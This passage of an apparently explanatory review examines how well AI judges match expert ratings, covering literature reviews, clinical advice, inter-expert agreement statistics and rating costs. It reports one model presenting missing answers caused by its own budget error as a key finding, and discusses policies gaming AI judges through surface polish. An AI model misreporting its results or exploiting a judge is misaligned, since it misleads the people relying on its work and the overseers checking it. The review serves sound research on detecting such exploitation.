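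A second AI judge would not have exposed this problem. On overall usefulness, Qwen3-235B agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 in 74.7% of comparisons but with the experts in only 60.6%. The scoring method pulls the second figure towards 50%, because the judge got half credit whenever the experts named no winner. Still, pairs of experts agreed 86.1% of the time on this question, so disagreement among experts is unlikely to explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that both models favour surface polish.

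The judge and the experts disagree about rank mostly over the human drafts. They rank the nine AI systems in the same order for overall usefulness, except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. Calculated from the published ratings, it is about 0.97 for the AI systems alone and 0.64 with the human drafts included. Zhao and colleagues report a lower figure, 0.467, perhaps because they used only the 500 sampled comparisons.

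An expert check usually compares a policy with its earlier version. In that case, AI wrote both texts, and this judge might measure the change more accurately than its scores for human drafts suggest. It would still be a poor reward for training a policy to write reviews as people do, because it gives such reviews low scores.

The ratings on the five separate questions suggest where a policy could gain unearned credit. The judge's ranking came closest to the experts' on coverage of the literature. The experts' overall verdicts followed their ratings of structure and research suggestions more closely than their ratings of coverage. Relative to its other ratings, GPT-5.2 also trailed the human drafts most in those two areas. A policy can improve its coverage by retrieving and listing more papers. Explaining how the papers relate to each other is harder, and the judge was worse at recognizing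 when a draft had done it.

Expert verdicts can also improve the judge. LitJudge is the same Qwen model with a longer prompt. The prompt adds up to three earlier comparisons with a similar structure and three on similar topics, together with the experts' verdicts, and three examples of worthwhile research gaps from human drafts. These additions raised the rank correlation for overall usefulness from 0.467 to 0.792, while the same number of randomly chosen examples raised it only to 0.634.

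A stronger judge achieved about as much without any examples. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 reached 0.770 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.809, and LitJudge's examples raised these scores to 0.952 and 0.976. A developer with only a few expert verdicts might therefore do better to start with a stronger judge and keep the verdicts for checking it.

The improvement may be overstated, since Zhao and colleagues used the same 500 comparisons for calibration and evaluation. They did find that the gains carried over to AI subfields excluded from calibration, and in a small biology study the correlation rose from 0.590 to 0.883. They also propose using LitJudge as a training signal, but their evidence comes from fixed drafts. A policy trained against it might learn to write research gaps that resemble the examples without finding real ones. Developers would need new expert votes to detect this, because the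 votes in the judge's prompt are no longer held out.

### Everyday research work

The research organization Epoch AI uses a different reference, the standard it sets for its own employees. In a first round, six models attempted 11 tasks from its daily work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

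In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the other models' abilities. A judge that read only the write-up could easily have given credit for an interesting result, while someone who knew how such experiments work would be more likely to suspect the setup.

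In a second round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a model can lead on automatic tests and still fall short of a professional standard. This is not a gap between AI judges and experts, because the index isn't an AI judge.

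### Clinical advice

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares AI tools' clinical advice on questions that doctors had asked at work. Its dataset, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions from 30 medical specialties. In 1,156 comparisons, 149 practising American physicians compared two anonymous answers to a question from their own specialty. They rated which was better on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. The answers came from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and OpenEvidence, a commercial AI tool for clinicians.

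The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five qualities. On accuracy, its win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude and Gemini were roughly even, at −1.5 and −2.1 points, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1. GPT-5.5 also came last on the other four qualities.

The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs of answers. They usually agreed with the physicians about the best system but often ordered the others differently. Feng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a judge puts every pair of systems in the same order as the physicians did and −1 if it reverses every pair. Four systems form six pairs, so the five qualities give 30 pairs in total, and the average tau can be converted into a number of matching pairs if there were no ties:

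| Judge | Average tau with physicians | Pairs in the same order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Jury of AI models | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

GPT-5.5 did worst as a judge because it strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness. A policy trained with GPT-5.5 as the judge might gain reward by writing more like GPT-5.5, though nobody tested this with a training run. In this study, that change would have moved the policy away from what physicians preferred.

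Combining the judges into a jury didn't solve the problem, as the jury was further from the physicians than Gemini or Claude was alone. A jury can cancel out errors that differ between its members, but it keeps the errors they share. One member with extreme preferences may also outweigh others with mild ones, and Feng and colleagues found that the AI judges generally reported larger differences between systems than the physicians did.

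Tau counts large and small mistakes equally. On accuracy, the physicians' results for Claude and Gemini differed by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. Swapping those two would lower a judge's tau as much as swapping Gemini and GPT-5.5, which were 19 points apart. Some of the mismatches in the table may therefore be harmless, and with so few pairs, a few near-ties can change tau considerably.

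OpenEvidence's role in the study may also make the physicians' ratings a less neutral reference. The company sent out the surveys and supplied the questions, which its own users had asked. Its tool received the highest ratings. About 52% of the physicians had an OpenEvidence account, and some of them may have been familiar with its style of answer.

To limit such bias, Feng and colleagues hid the systems' names, displayed all answers in the same format and analysed users and non-users separately. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians without an account, but it did not disappear. OpenEvidence also led by 14.1 points in accuracy on questions from HealthBench, which did not come from its platform. The AI judges, which were not users of the platform, usually ranked it first too. Familiarity may have increased the lead, but it probably does not explain all of it.

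### Outputs from before and after training

To measure exploitation itself, experts have to rate a policy's outputs from before and after it was optimized against a judge. Very few published studies include such ratings. Goel and colleagues' test of research plans is one of the most complete, and Li and colleagues report two much smaller checks.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* tested a lighter form of optimization, in which the judge selects among finished outputs and the policy doesn't change. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing text. Fine-tuned versions of the same models then produced 20 edits of each draft, and the researchers' reward model chose the one it scored highest. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a random edit and the reward model's choice, with three writers ranking each set.

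The edit the reward model selected had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best. A random edit averaged 2.09 and the first draft 2.26, so selection improved the ranking more than editing alone did. The reward model may have contributed even more than this, because the researchers had already removed any edit it scored below the first draft.

The writers agreed with the reward model about which of two versions was better 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the model's scores differed by more than 1 point on a 10-point scale. A single writer agreed with the model 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. Developers could use the same comparison to look for exploitation. If the judge is sound, experts should agree with it more often as the score difference grows. If agreement falls among the highest-scoring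 outputs, those scores probably come from something other than quality.

Li and colleagues went further and trained a policy, Qwen3.5-27B, to write missing paper sections with their repaired rubrics as the reward. They trained it in two rounds. Before each round, they built a new set of rubrics to find faults that the current model still had, and after the second they built a third set for testing only. GPT-5.6 scored the results, while a different model had served as the judge in training. On this scale, the human originals score 10:

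| Version of the policy | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on both sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The first round of training raised the policy's training score but sharply lowered its score on the second set of rubrics. Part of the drop was to be expected, since the researchers had designed the second set to find that version's weaknesses. But the untrained policy had scored 10.4 on the same set, so training had made the policy worse in some way. Judged by the training score alone, the model appeared to write better than the human authors.

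For the expert check, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 760 times. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the improvement precisely, since the true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. The comparison also tested the trained model as a whole, so it can't show whether readers would have noticed the damage after the first round.

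Authors can judge well what belongs in a section of their own paper, but these authors had also designed the training method and knew which faults it targeted. They describe the untrained model's sections as unfocused miniatures of the whole paper, a habit they could have recognized without labels. Outside experts would have provided stronger evidence. The paper also doesn't report an AI judge's win rate on the same pairs, which is needed to calculate the gap between the judge and the experts.

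The same researchers also preferred the trained model on story continuations, by 19 to 1, while its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. They found that the untrained model often failed to match the story's style and used clichéd similes. They aren't described as professional fiction writers, so their judgment is closer to a check by attentive readers than to an expert rating.

A program that counted features of the text found changes that the judge's rubric score and the preference count did not show. The average sentence had grown from 13.4 to 27.1 words, while the human originals averaged 17.1. Semicolons had become almost ten times as common and exceeded the human rate. When the researchers added a reward for staying close to the human figures, the average sentence shortened to 19.7 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The rubric score therefore did not reflect how far the sentences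 had moved from the human figures, and the 19-to-1 preference shows only that readers considered the new text better overall.

In all of these tests, the experts confirmed that optimization had improved the outputs, but the researchers had taken precautions against exploitation. Goel and colleagues had chosen an early version of their policy, the reward model for edited text had learned from professional writers, and Li and colleagues had rebuilt their rubrics around human work. In the runs where exploitation was most severe, such as those by Liu and colleagues, AI models supplied the gold ratings. The closest equivalent with human raters is the 2020 experiment with Reddit summaries, where trained labellers rated policies that the researchers had deliberately over-optimized. A comparable test for specialists would give them blinded outputs from a failed medical or research run and measure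 how much of the judge's false gain also appeared in their ratings.

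## How much experts disagree and what that does to the check

An expert check uses the experts' average verdict as its reference, but experts often disagree about the same output. This disagreement makes a real improvement look smaller and makes it harder to detect. Defenders of AI judges also often cite this disagreement, arguing that a judge can't be expected to agree with experts more closely than experts agree with each other.

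### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two physicians each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They both accept 72, both reject 12, and disagree on the other 16, with each accepting eight that the other rejects. Their raw agreement is 84%.

Much of this could be chance, because each physician accepts 80% of the answers. Two people who accepted 80% at random would both accept 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

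κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

One study can have higher raw agreement than another but a lower kappa, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports that physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three AI models sorted rubric criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.43.

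### How often experts agree

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts from each occupation compared AI work with a human professional's on 220 of these tasks. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. These figures give half credit when one rater declares a tie and the other picks a winner. The grader agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because AI models tend to favour their own answers.

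In finance and law, some AI judges have agreed with experts about as closely as experts agree with each other. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) had two experts and several AI judges mark answers to 101 tasks against rubrics that professionals had written. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. The average kappa with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *PRBench* used o4-mini as its judge because it was cheaper to run.

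Agreement was much lower on research reports. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports that an AI system had written about its own experiments, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The AI judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so ten pairs are too few to show that the judge agreed with experts more often than they agreed with each other.

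Part of this spread comes from the question experts are asked. They agree more easily on whether an answer mentions a particular tax rule than on which of two reports is better. Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a 2026 study of long research answers, found substantially higher agreement on three systems of clearly different quality than on six that included several similar ones. Agreement in GDPval was also highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. If training changed a policy's outputs only slightly, experts comparing the old and new versions may agree less than experts do in published comparisons of different systems.

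### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the pairs. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all pairs.

The researchers fitted a model in which each mark depends on an overall average, the physician and the criterion. The variance in the marks divides as follows:

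| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means few of them were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Replacing the harshest graders would therefore do little to make such ratings more consistent.

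The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement and real differences between answers, because the model has no term for the case. It can be roughly divided because each mark is either 0 or 1. If two physicians disagree 22% of the time, the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance. Subtracting the physicians' 2.4% leaves roughly 58% for other disagreement about the same case. The last 23% or so comes from differences between cases that the criterion does not explain, including differences in answer quality.

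Borgohain and Mariathas found little that predicted which cases would cause disagreement. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, although it explained 15.8% of the variance in the marks. No two medical specialties differed reliably. A statistical model that used the full text of each case did no better than chance. A developer therefore cannot easily tell in advance which outputs need extra raters.

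Physicians disagreed most about borderline answers. The disagreement rate was 1.9% where nearly all marks were passes and 38.5% where fewer than half were. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because physicians must split to produce a pass rate near 50%. When the researchers left each case out of its own quality score, the pattern weakened but remained, explaining about 3% of the variance.

Missing information also raised disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty, 13.4% for those where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 28.0% for those with missing context or ambiguous wording. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that an answer should admit a known medical uncertainty, but have to make their own assumptions when the prompt leaves out the patient's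 age or medication. Complete task descriptions should therefore reduce disagreement, but only modestly, since these labels explain just 3.4% of the variance.

No physician marked the same case twice, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the disagreement comes from differences of opinion and how much from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

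### Mistakes and different standards

Experts may sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored AI-generated business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They argue that experts can apply different but reasonable standards, and that a single correct score may not exist. They also tried to align an AI model with the experts. Before any adaptation, the model's scores exactly matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time, which suggests that the experts used the scale very differently.

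In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked experts in seven fields to compare answers and explain their choices. In the four fields with more than one expert, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in how experts weighed qualities such as completeness and accuracy.

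Experts also disagree with their own earlier scores, so different standards can't explain all of the disagreement between them. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the number of rescored cases may have been very small.

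HealthBench's 2.4% physician effect does not rule out physicians having different standards either, because it reflects only how strict or lenient each physician is overall. A physician who is strict about drug doses and relaxed about tone could have an average pass rate and still disagree with colleagues often. Yes-or-no criteria also leave less room for personal standards than an overall score for a business plan does.

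If experts disagree because they make random mistakes, averaging their verdicts brings the result closer to the right answer. If they disagree because they have different standards, a 60% win rate may mean that the trained model is better by the standards of 60% of them. Adding raters would give a more precise estimate of that share, but it would not settle which model is better.

The problem also affects the choice of a judge. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied 11 rating tasks where more than one rating could be reasonable. Most such tasks force raters to pick one. Judges chosen by their agreement with these forced ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with a method that let raters mark every rating they considered reasonable.

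### What disagreement does to a win rate

Suppose that each pair of outputs has a better one, and that an expert identifies it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If they agree 71% of the time, as in GDPval, p is about 0.82. Now suppose that the trained model's output is truly better in 65% of pairs. Experts choose the trained model when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong:

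0.65 × 0.82 + 0.35 × 0.18 ≈ 0.60.

The experts therefore report a win rate of about 60%. *BERT-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 study of automatic graders, uses the same kind of correction to estimate a grader's accuracy when the labels used to test it contain errors.

A smaller effect takes more comparisons to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number of comparisons is

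n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ d²,

where d is the distance between the observed win rate and 50%. Perfect raters would observe 65%, so d is 0.15 and n is about 87. Experts who agree 71% of the time observe 59.7%, so d is 0.097 and n is about 207. The table applies the same calculation to other levels of agreement, including the 58% for research reports and the roughly 86% for the literature reviews that Zhao and colleagues studied:

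| Agreement between two experts | Each expert's accuracy | Observed win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 65.0% | 87 |
| 86% | 92% | 62.7% | 121 |
| 71% | 82% | 59.7% | 207 |
| 58% | 70% | 56.0% | 544 |

Noise also distorts the judge–expert gap. If an AI judge correctly reported the 65% win rate and experts observed 60%, the gap would be about 5 points without any exploitation. A developer can correct for this by dividing the experts' gain by 2p − 1, which is about 0.65 here and brings the 9.7-point gain back to 15 points.

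The calculation assumes that there are no ties, that every comparison uses a different task, and that each pair has a correct answer. It also assumes that the experts are equally accurate, make their mistakes independently and find every pair equally difficult. GDPval gives half credit for ties, so at least the first assumption fails and 82% is only an approximation.

The least realistic assumption is that all pairs are equally difficult. If experts were instead always right on 42% of pairs and guessed on the rest, they would still agree 71% of the time, but their average accuracy would be only 71%. If the trained model is equally likely to be better in easy and hard pairs, its observed win rate would then be 56.3%. Detecting the difference would take about 494 comparisons, so the figure of 207 is optimistic.

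### More raters reduce noise but not shared bias

If three experts with 82% accuracy rate each pair independently, their majority verdict is right about 92% of the time. The observed win rate rises to 62.5%, and the number of tasks needed falls from 207 to about 125. With five experts, the majority is right about 96% of the time.

Averaging helps less when raters make the same mistakes. *Why LLMs Give In*, a 2026 study of AI models that yield to false medical claims, accounts for this when planning its human ratings. Compared with a single rater, the average of k raters has a variance of

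(1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k,

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, a second rater halves the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, it removes only a quarter, and no number of raters can remove more than half.

A rater's habits also carry over from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, on one dataset, accounting for these habits raised the best number of raters for a reliable test from 40 to 100. An analysis that treats hundreds of ratings from a few experts as independent will therefore look more certain than it should.

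Averaging more experts' ratings may not remove a bias they share. Suppose the trained model's answer is truly better in 55% of pairs. In another 10%, its answer is worse but longer, and every expert prefers it for its length. The experts then favor the model in 65% of pairs, and adding raters makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. The bias also makes the experts agree more often, so high agreement cannot show that their verdicts are right.

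### Whether matching the experts is good enough

Developers often accept an AI judge if it agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) makes this a formal standard. Its human raters had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other, and 27 of 54 AI judges came close enough to count as human-like. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) applies a similar test to three judging tasks. Five experts relabelled samples of the judges' decisions without seeing the original labels. On all three tasks, agreement between judge and expert fell within the range found between pairs of experts.

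There is a good argument for this standard. If replacing one expert with another changes as many verdicts as replacing an expert with the judge, it is hard to see why the judge should have to do better. A single expert's mistakes also limit how well any judge can score. In the study of research reports, experts agreed 58% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each expert would be right about 70% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match a single expert only about 70% of the time, so GPT-5.5's 68% would be almost as high as possible. A judge that applies one standard consistently could be more reliable than any of the experts whose ratings developers use to test it.

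The same figures would appear if the judge and the experts shared a preference for polished reports. A scoring method can agree moderately with people without understanding the content. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested a method that used only surface features of the text. The method reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons.

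Disagreement among experts also makes parity easier to reach. When two people split on a yes-or-no question, any third answer must match one of them, even if a coin toss produced it. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, show the effect with a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. They compared Claude 3 Sonnet's labels with those of five people, using Krippendorff's alpha:

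| Items | Agreement among people | Agreement between AI and the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four people agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The AI appeared slightly better than human overall, but it gave a different label on about 11% of the items where all five people agreed. The score of 1.00 in that row is automatic because Elangovan and colleagues selected items on which people agreed. The 11% is still informative because the human label is most likely to be right on those items.

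The same test can give a reassuring result. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) looked at items where all five human raters agreed. The AI judge matched them 93% of the time on a yes-or-no scale, but only 63% on a scale with more levels. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) instead relies on the judge agreeing with the human raters about as well as they agree with each other. The two raters had a kappa of only 0.395 with each other, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469 on the same 30 items. A good judge with a difficult task could produce this result, but the raters agreed too little for the comparison to rule out a poor judge.

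Consistent ratings are not necessarily accurate either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges scored analyses of human rights cases for comprehensiveness. The judges agreed with each other more (alpha of 0.41) than the human annotators did (0.09), but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, between 0.16 and 0.33. The human average was noisy, which would lower these correlations.

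Even if a judge truly reached parity with experts on ordinary outputs, we would not know what happens when a model is trained against it, because agreement figures do not show whether the judge's errors mostly go in one direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that failed an AI agent for not flagging a stray punctuation mark, while a human expert thought a three-year commercial commitment mattered far more. Training against that judge would reward an agent for paying attention to typos.

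A judge that reaches parity with human raters can still be fooled. *Judge's Verdict* classes GPT-OSS-120B as one of 27 human-like judges, with a kappa of 0.756, but Liu and colleagues' policy fooled it when it served as their gold judge. The two studies used different tasks, so this is not a direct test of parity.

Parity is therefore a reasonable standard for comparing finished models that nobody has optimized against the judge or a similar one. If the judge supplies the training reward, developers need to measure agreement again on outputs from late in training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) did this for factual questions with known answers, using human annotators to check 100 outputs from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. None of the AI judges accepted an answer that the annotators had rejected, and most agreed with the annotators more often after training. A sample of 100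 could miss false acceptances that occur in up to about 3% of outputs, but it would almost certainly reveal a trick that had spread to a large share of them. This check is harder for essays or clinical advice, where human verdicts are much noisier.

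## What expert ratings cost and how few can suffice

If experts agree about as often as they do in GDPval, it takes about 207 comparisons to detect that a trained model is truly better in 65% of pairs. The cost of these comparisons depends on how long each one takes, how hard it is to find qualified raters, how many experts rate each pair and how often a new model requires fresh ratings.

### How long a rating takes

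GDPval comparisons are slow because experts grade finished work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. They read the request, open any reference files and check the work against them. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average. Their software recorded an average of 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a given task.

The physicians in the Real-POCQi study were much faster, taking a median of 127 seconds to give all five ratings for a pair of answers. The mean was 291.5 seconds, but a standard deviation of 27 minutes suggests some physicians left the page open while doing something else. Feng and colleagues excluded 18 ratings that took less than 10 seconds.

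Two minutes is barely enough time to read some of these answers, and leaves none to look anything up. One pair, about which laboratory tests to order each year after weight-loss surgery, contains more than 500 words, which take over two minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A specialist could still notice a missing vitamin test from memory. But another question in the study asks for a percentage from a particular rectal cancer trial, and few physicians could confirm that number without opening the trial report. A two-minute rating of that answer would mostly measure whether the number sounds plausible.

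Two of the five ratings covered the quality of an answer's sources and its ease of verification. In the main analysis, physicians saw the text without its citations, so they had to rely on what the text mentioned. Their agreement on ease of verification was close to chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.09, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 for the other qualities. The study doesn't show that more time would have helped, but a developer who suspects that a policy misreports its sources should give raters the sources and enough time to open them.

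### Specialists, repeat ratings and new models

Specialists are hard to recruit even for short, paid tasks. The Real-POCQi survey went to 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) completed it. Feng and colleagues had sampled questions from 36 specialties but obtained ratings in only 30.

Having three experts rate each task instead of one reduces the number of tasks needed from 207 to about 125, but raises the number of ratings from 207 to 375. One expert per task is therefore cheaper if expert time is the main expense, while three make more sense when suitable tasks are scarce. Even with one expert per task, some tasks need a second rating so that researchers can measure agreement between experts.

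Every new model needs its own ratings. For GDPval, three experts graded each of three outputs on 220 tasks, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the cost of a review at $86 from median wages, so a full set would cost about $170,000. They note that their experts could probably earn more than the median. But an expert who already knows a task may need less than the estimated 109 minutes to grade it again. Feng and colleagues say the cost of collecting new ratings each time models change is a barrier to keeping such tests current.

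Researchers can get more ratings from each hour of reading by asking several questions about the same output. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research reports, ten annotators with PhD-level training marked 3,695 report-criterion pairs from only 12 reports, or about 308 criteria per report. That many marks can show whether a judge applies the criteria correctly. They are much weaker evidence of which of two models writes better reports, because 12 reports is a small sample however many marks each one receives.

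### The price of 207 comparisons

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to grade AI work, gave an average rate of $86 an hour on its website in January 2026. Angelo (2026) reports this figure for Fortune in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, along with job listings that paid between $10 and $150. By October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, cite rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. If each comparison takes one hour, the raters' pay comes to:

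| Hourly rate | Basis | Pay for 207 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| $86 | Mercor's stated average | $17,802 |
| $150 | Highest rate in Mercor's listings | $31,050 |
| $400 | Civil rights attorneys | $82,800 |
| $500 | Upper rate for oncologists | $103,500 |

An AI judge costs far less than experts. In *DRBench Pro*, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 2,304 reports for $629.11, or about 27 cents each. At that rate, grading two reports for each of 207 comparisons would cost about $113, less than a hundredth of the cheapest expert total. Short texts cost even less to grade. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models cost $0.37 to $4.11 to mark 1,000 pairs of a text and a criterion.

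Most of the difference comes from the time experts need. At the physicians' median of 127 seconds, 207 comparisons would take about 7.3 hours and cost around $630 at Mercor's average rate. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study in which 51 lawyers evaluated AI legal work, lies between these extremes. It values time at $1,000 an hour for lawyers from partner firms and $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company, for a total of $48,500, or about $16 for each of 3,069 judgments. Even if all the time were valued at $125 an hour, the lawyers would have averaged less than eight minutes per judgment.

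A large developer can afford a few hundred expert comparisons at the end of a project, but not expert scores for every output in a training run. AI judging for the whole short-story run cost about $60, which would buy 42 minutes of expert time at Mercor's average rate.

### Choosing which outputs experts rate

A developer with a small budget may want experts to rate only suspicious outputs, such as those on which two AI judges disagree. This finds errors efficiently, but it will overestimate the error rate unless the developer corrects for the selection.

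Suppose a judge scores 1,000 outputs and a second AI judge disagrees with it on 200. The first judge is wrong about 80 of these disputed outputs and 40 of the other 800, so its true error rate is 12%. Experts rate 100 of the disputed outputs and find 40 errors, then rate 40 of the others and find 2. The raw error rate in this sample is 42 out of 140, or 30%, because disputed outputs make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

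*Inverse probability weighting* corrects this by counting each rated output in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A disputed output had a 1 in 2 chance, so it counts as 2. Each of the others had a 1 in 20 chance, so it counts as 20:

(40 × 2 + 2 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = 12%.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that researchers who set the selection probabilities know them exactly. In many studies with missing data, researchers have to estimate these probabilities.

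Weighting makes the estimate sensitive to individual errors among the lightly sampled outputs. If the experts had found three errors among the 40 undisputed outputs, the estimate would have risen from 12% to 14%. Weighting also cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of selection. If experts had rated only disputed outputs, they would have missed the 40 errors on which both judges agreed, which are the errors a shared bias would cause.

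Having experts rate only the outputs whose scores rose most during training creates a different problem. Even an unbiased judge makes random errors, and many of the largest rises will include errors that happened to favour the new output. Experts will then report less improvement than the judge, which looks like exploitation even if there is none. These outputs are useful for finding tricks that exploit the judge, but developers should measure the gap between judge and expert ratings on a random or properly weighted sample.

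Unell and colleagues use AI ratings to choose a more representative sample for experts to rate. Their method, Metric Match, draws 20 random subsets and measures how well the judge agrees with other AI models on each. Experts then rate the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full set. Compared with random selection, the method reduced the average error in estimates of the judge's agreement with humans by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer human ratings. In a medical example, it saved $1,041.67. It works only to the extent that subsets that are unusual for the AI models are also unusual for humans, and it measures the judge's reliability rather than whether the policy improved.

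### Correcting the judge's average

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many cheap judge scores with a few expert ratings. It takes the judge's average over a large number of outputs and corrects it by the average difference between experts and judge on a smaller random sample:

estimate = judge's mean on N outputs + mean of (expert − judge) on n other outputs.

Suppose the judge prefers the trained model in 80% of 2,000 pairs. Experts and the judge then both compare another 100 pairs, where the judge prefers the trained model in 78 and the experts in 58. The average difference is −20 points, so the corrected win rate is

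80 − 20 = 60%.

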